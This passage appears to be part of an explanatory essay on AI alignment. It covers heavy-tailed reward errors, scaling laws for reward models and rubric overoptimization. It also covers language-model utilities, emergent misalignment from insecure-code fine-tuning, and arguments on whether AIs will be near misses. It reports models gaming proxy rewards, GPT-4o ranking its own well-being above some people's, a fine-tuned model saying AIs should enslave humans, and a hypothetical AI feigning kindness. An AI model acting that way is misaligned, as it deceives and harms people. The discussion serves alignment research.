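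Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². A model could learn to give an answer with an error of a million once in every 10,000 answers, and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score would rise by 100, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.002. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 100. So with heavy tails, a model can get a very high proxy score while barely changing and doing no better by people's standards. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

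The same distinction affects what an AI would lose. The AI lost only 10% when U and V had a correlation of 0.9 across a billion futures, which a normally distributed error in V could produce. But suppose U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V equals U plus an independent error whose chance of exceeding t is 1/t². Among a billion futures, the largest error will be around 30,000, while the best U-score will be about 6. The AI's favourite future will almost certainly have an enormous error, so each side will lose nearly everything in the other's favourite. Capping V could protect the AI from such a loss without protecting people, as in the railway example.

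Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model, then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. One set of results was ambiguous, but overall the rewards looked light-tailed. Even if a model used the best input from the search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. However, the reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. Future reward models might also have heavier tails.

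Developers could also penalize Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Rényi divergence reacts more strongly when a very rare answer becomes much more common. In the example with the million-point error, one version of it is about 9, while the KL divergence is 0.002. The researchers prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy score can rise, even for a range of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, a Rényi penalty kept the proxy closer to the gold score than a KL penalty did.

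### How much optimization a proxy can withstand

Grace expected more training data to make an AI's values more accurate, and Gao and colleagues' results support this, but newer experiments suggest that the benefits grow slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest gold score that could be reached by optimizing against each proxy. The improvement over the starting point grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship fitted well for proxies of three sizes and still held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

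If the improvement were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion. Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which answers have random, independent qualities and comparisons only help identify the best of the answers compared. A person's values are probably more regular than the qualities in this model, so an AI might learn them faster. But the same pattern appeared in their experiments with real language models, which could generalize from one answer to another.

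*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a proxy's errors do the most damage when they concern the very best answers. A proxy that ranks those answers in reverse order can seem adequate under light optimization, then fail badly as optimization increases. One that ranks the top 10% correctly can misjudge all the rest and still give nearly the best possible results under moderate optimization. Similarly, the two losses depend only on disagreements about H and A. In an experiment on health questions, the researchers improved a scoring rubric by comparing excellent answers with one another. The language model they trained with it won 34.4% of comparisons against a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the original rubric.

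Rubrics can still fail the way reward models do. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to score each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger judge from another company graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and fell to around 28% by step 600, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

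The model had learned general-purpose tricks, such as following a template in its answers. To make such tricks less rewarding, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. The stronger judge's score on the science questions then fell by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5. That judge can be wrong too, but a constant bias wouldn't explain why its score fell while the other rose.

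An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The falls in the rubric experiments were partial, roughly a tenth of the peak for medicine and a third for science. But these models were only choosing among pieces of text, and had far less power than an AI that could rearrange a planet.

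Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that much greater capability would make the results far worse. They consider an AI with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes, in a world where almost every outcome is nearly worthless to the designer. Under their conditions, a capable enough AI will cause a catastrophe with virtually any such goal, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. A comparison between two options supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons supply at most 300,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes. But their argument, like Carlsmith's version of extremal Goodhart, relies heavily on assuming that most outcomes are nearly worthless, and the experiments with reward models don't test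 that assumption.

### What language models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure language models' preferences. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, each described in a short text. They then fitted utilities to these choices, allowing some randomness when two outcomes were nearly equal. The utilities fit the choices of larger models better, and larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The larger models therefore have something resembling V, at least for outcomes that can be described in a sentence.

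Some of these utilities were far from what developers would want. In one comparison, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked its own well-being above that of some people. The first error involves something people also value, human life, but GPT-4o's weights are very different from theirs. The calculation that limited the loss to about 20% for the AI with extra weight on nature would allow a loss of up to 90% if the AI and people disagreed tenfold about how to trade one good for another. The actual loss could be much smaller, since a good future needn't sacrifice one country's people for another's.

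The tenfold figure is less reliable than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve in which utility rises with the natural logarithm of the number of lives, so a modest difference in utility corresponds to a large difference in lives. For example, if two curves each have a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between them implies an exchange rate of ten to one. Their method also requires a model to choose even if it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that such apparent preferences can change with the format of the question, and that GPT-4o's apparent bias between countries largely disappeared when it could give a neutral answer.

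Even if a model's answers are stable, they might not predict what it would do with real power. The outcomes on the list are mostly familiar, so the choices are weak evidence of how a model would rate more exotic futures. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, including on new questions, so some of these errors may be fairly easy to correct once somebody finds them.

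No published study appears to have asked models to rate a human-run future against one shaped by their own values. Researchers could do this by asking a model to choose between a guaranteed human-run future and a gamble that yields either its own preferred future or an empty universe. The risk of an empty universe at which the model was indifferent would be the share of its preferred future's value that it would lose in the human-run one. But developers train models to talk about human control in approved ways, so the answers might reflect that training rather than what the model would pursue.

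### Narrow training and broad changes

A small change in training can cause a large change in behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The trained model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model almost never did. On a broader set they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

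When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same code without becoming misaligned elsewhere, so the code alone didn't cause the misalignment. A likely explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like an assistant that doesn't mind harming people, on other subjects as well as code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) provides some support for this. It identifies a pattern of activity inside the model that it associates with a "toxic persona", and reports that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

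These results count against the assumption that faults in training will leave only slight errors in an AI's values. A few thousand examples on one narrow subject changed a model much more than a slightly different weight on nature would. The change also appeared across many subjects, unlike the isolated spike that Cross and colleagues add to a value function. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that stronger optimization can also lead models to learn more than isolated tricks. However, most of the trained model's answers were still acceptable, and what a chatbot says about enslaving humans is weak evidence about what it would choose if it controlled the future. The change is also easy to reverse, which is encouraging provided that developers notice it.

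### Whether near misses are likely

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with alien goals. They think developers don't design an AI's motives, so it ends up with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. They often compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with other goals.

Carlsmith disputes part of this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. Evolution couldn't have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because people had no concept of it until recently. But language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing before developers train them to behave well, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Carlsmith also thinks that if bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations counts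 as evidence, good behaviour should too. When current models misbehave, they mostly seem to pursue recognizable goals, such as finishing a task or being helpful.

He still finds it quite plausible that their motives are alien underneath. He grants, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile under extreme optimization and that current methods wouldn't give an AI exactly the right long-term goals. His main reply is that developers should mostly avoid giving AIs long-term goals of their own. They should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be useful despite making some mistakes no person would make. Similarly, an AI without human motives could still refuse to misbehave in every situation it actually meets.

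This makes the size of V(A) − V(H) less important, because such an AI wouldn't compare two long-term futures to decide whether to accept correction. But Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its refusals didn't cover. Alien motives would also make it harder to predict how those refusals would apply in new situations, and developers might have to get the refusals right on the first attempt that mattered.

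Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, agrees that current language models mostly seem nice, but expects future AIs to be so different that they won't be near misses. He argues that language models get nearly all their abilities by imitating people. In his partly invented example, a model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof before training, a 0.1% chance after learning from human text, and a 30% chance after later training. Measured in powers of ten, about 95% of the improvement comes from human text. He thinks models pick up human habits and desires along with the abilities, which is why their kindness usually isn't an act.

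Byrnes expects a new kind of AI that will instead learn through reinforcement, somewhat as brains do. It could study people closely without coming to share their values. If you see a man queue for ice cream, you learn that queuing gets you ice cream, but you won't want to queue unless you already want some or want to fit in. An AI without social instincts would learn about people in the same detached way and treat them as something to exploit. It might act kindly while that was useful, and training that rewarded kind behaviour would reward this just as it would real kindness.

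For such an AI, a human-aligned future would probably be worth very little, whether or not human values are fragile. Byrnes's argument depends on a change in AI design that may not happen, although he thinks language models could move in the same direction as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. His main exception is that programmers might write a reward function that makes kindness valuable to the AI for its own sake, as it is for most people. Nobody knows how to do that yet. If programmers succeeded, the AI might again be nearly aligned, and how much it lost in a human-aligned future would depend on how its kindness differed from human kindness.
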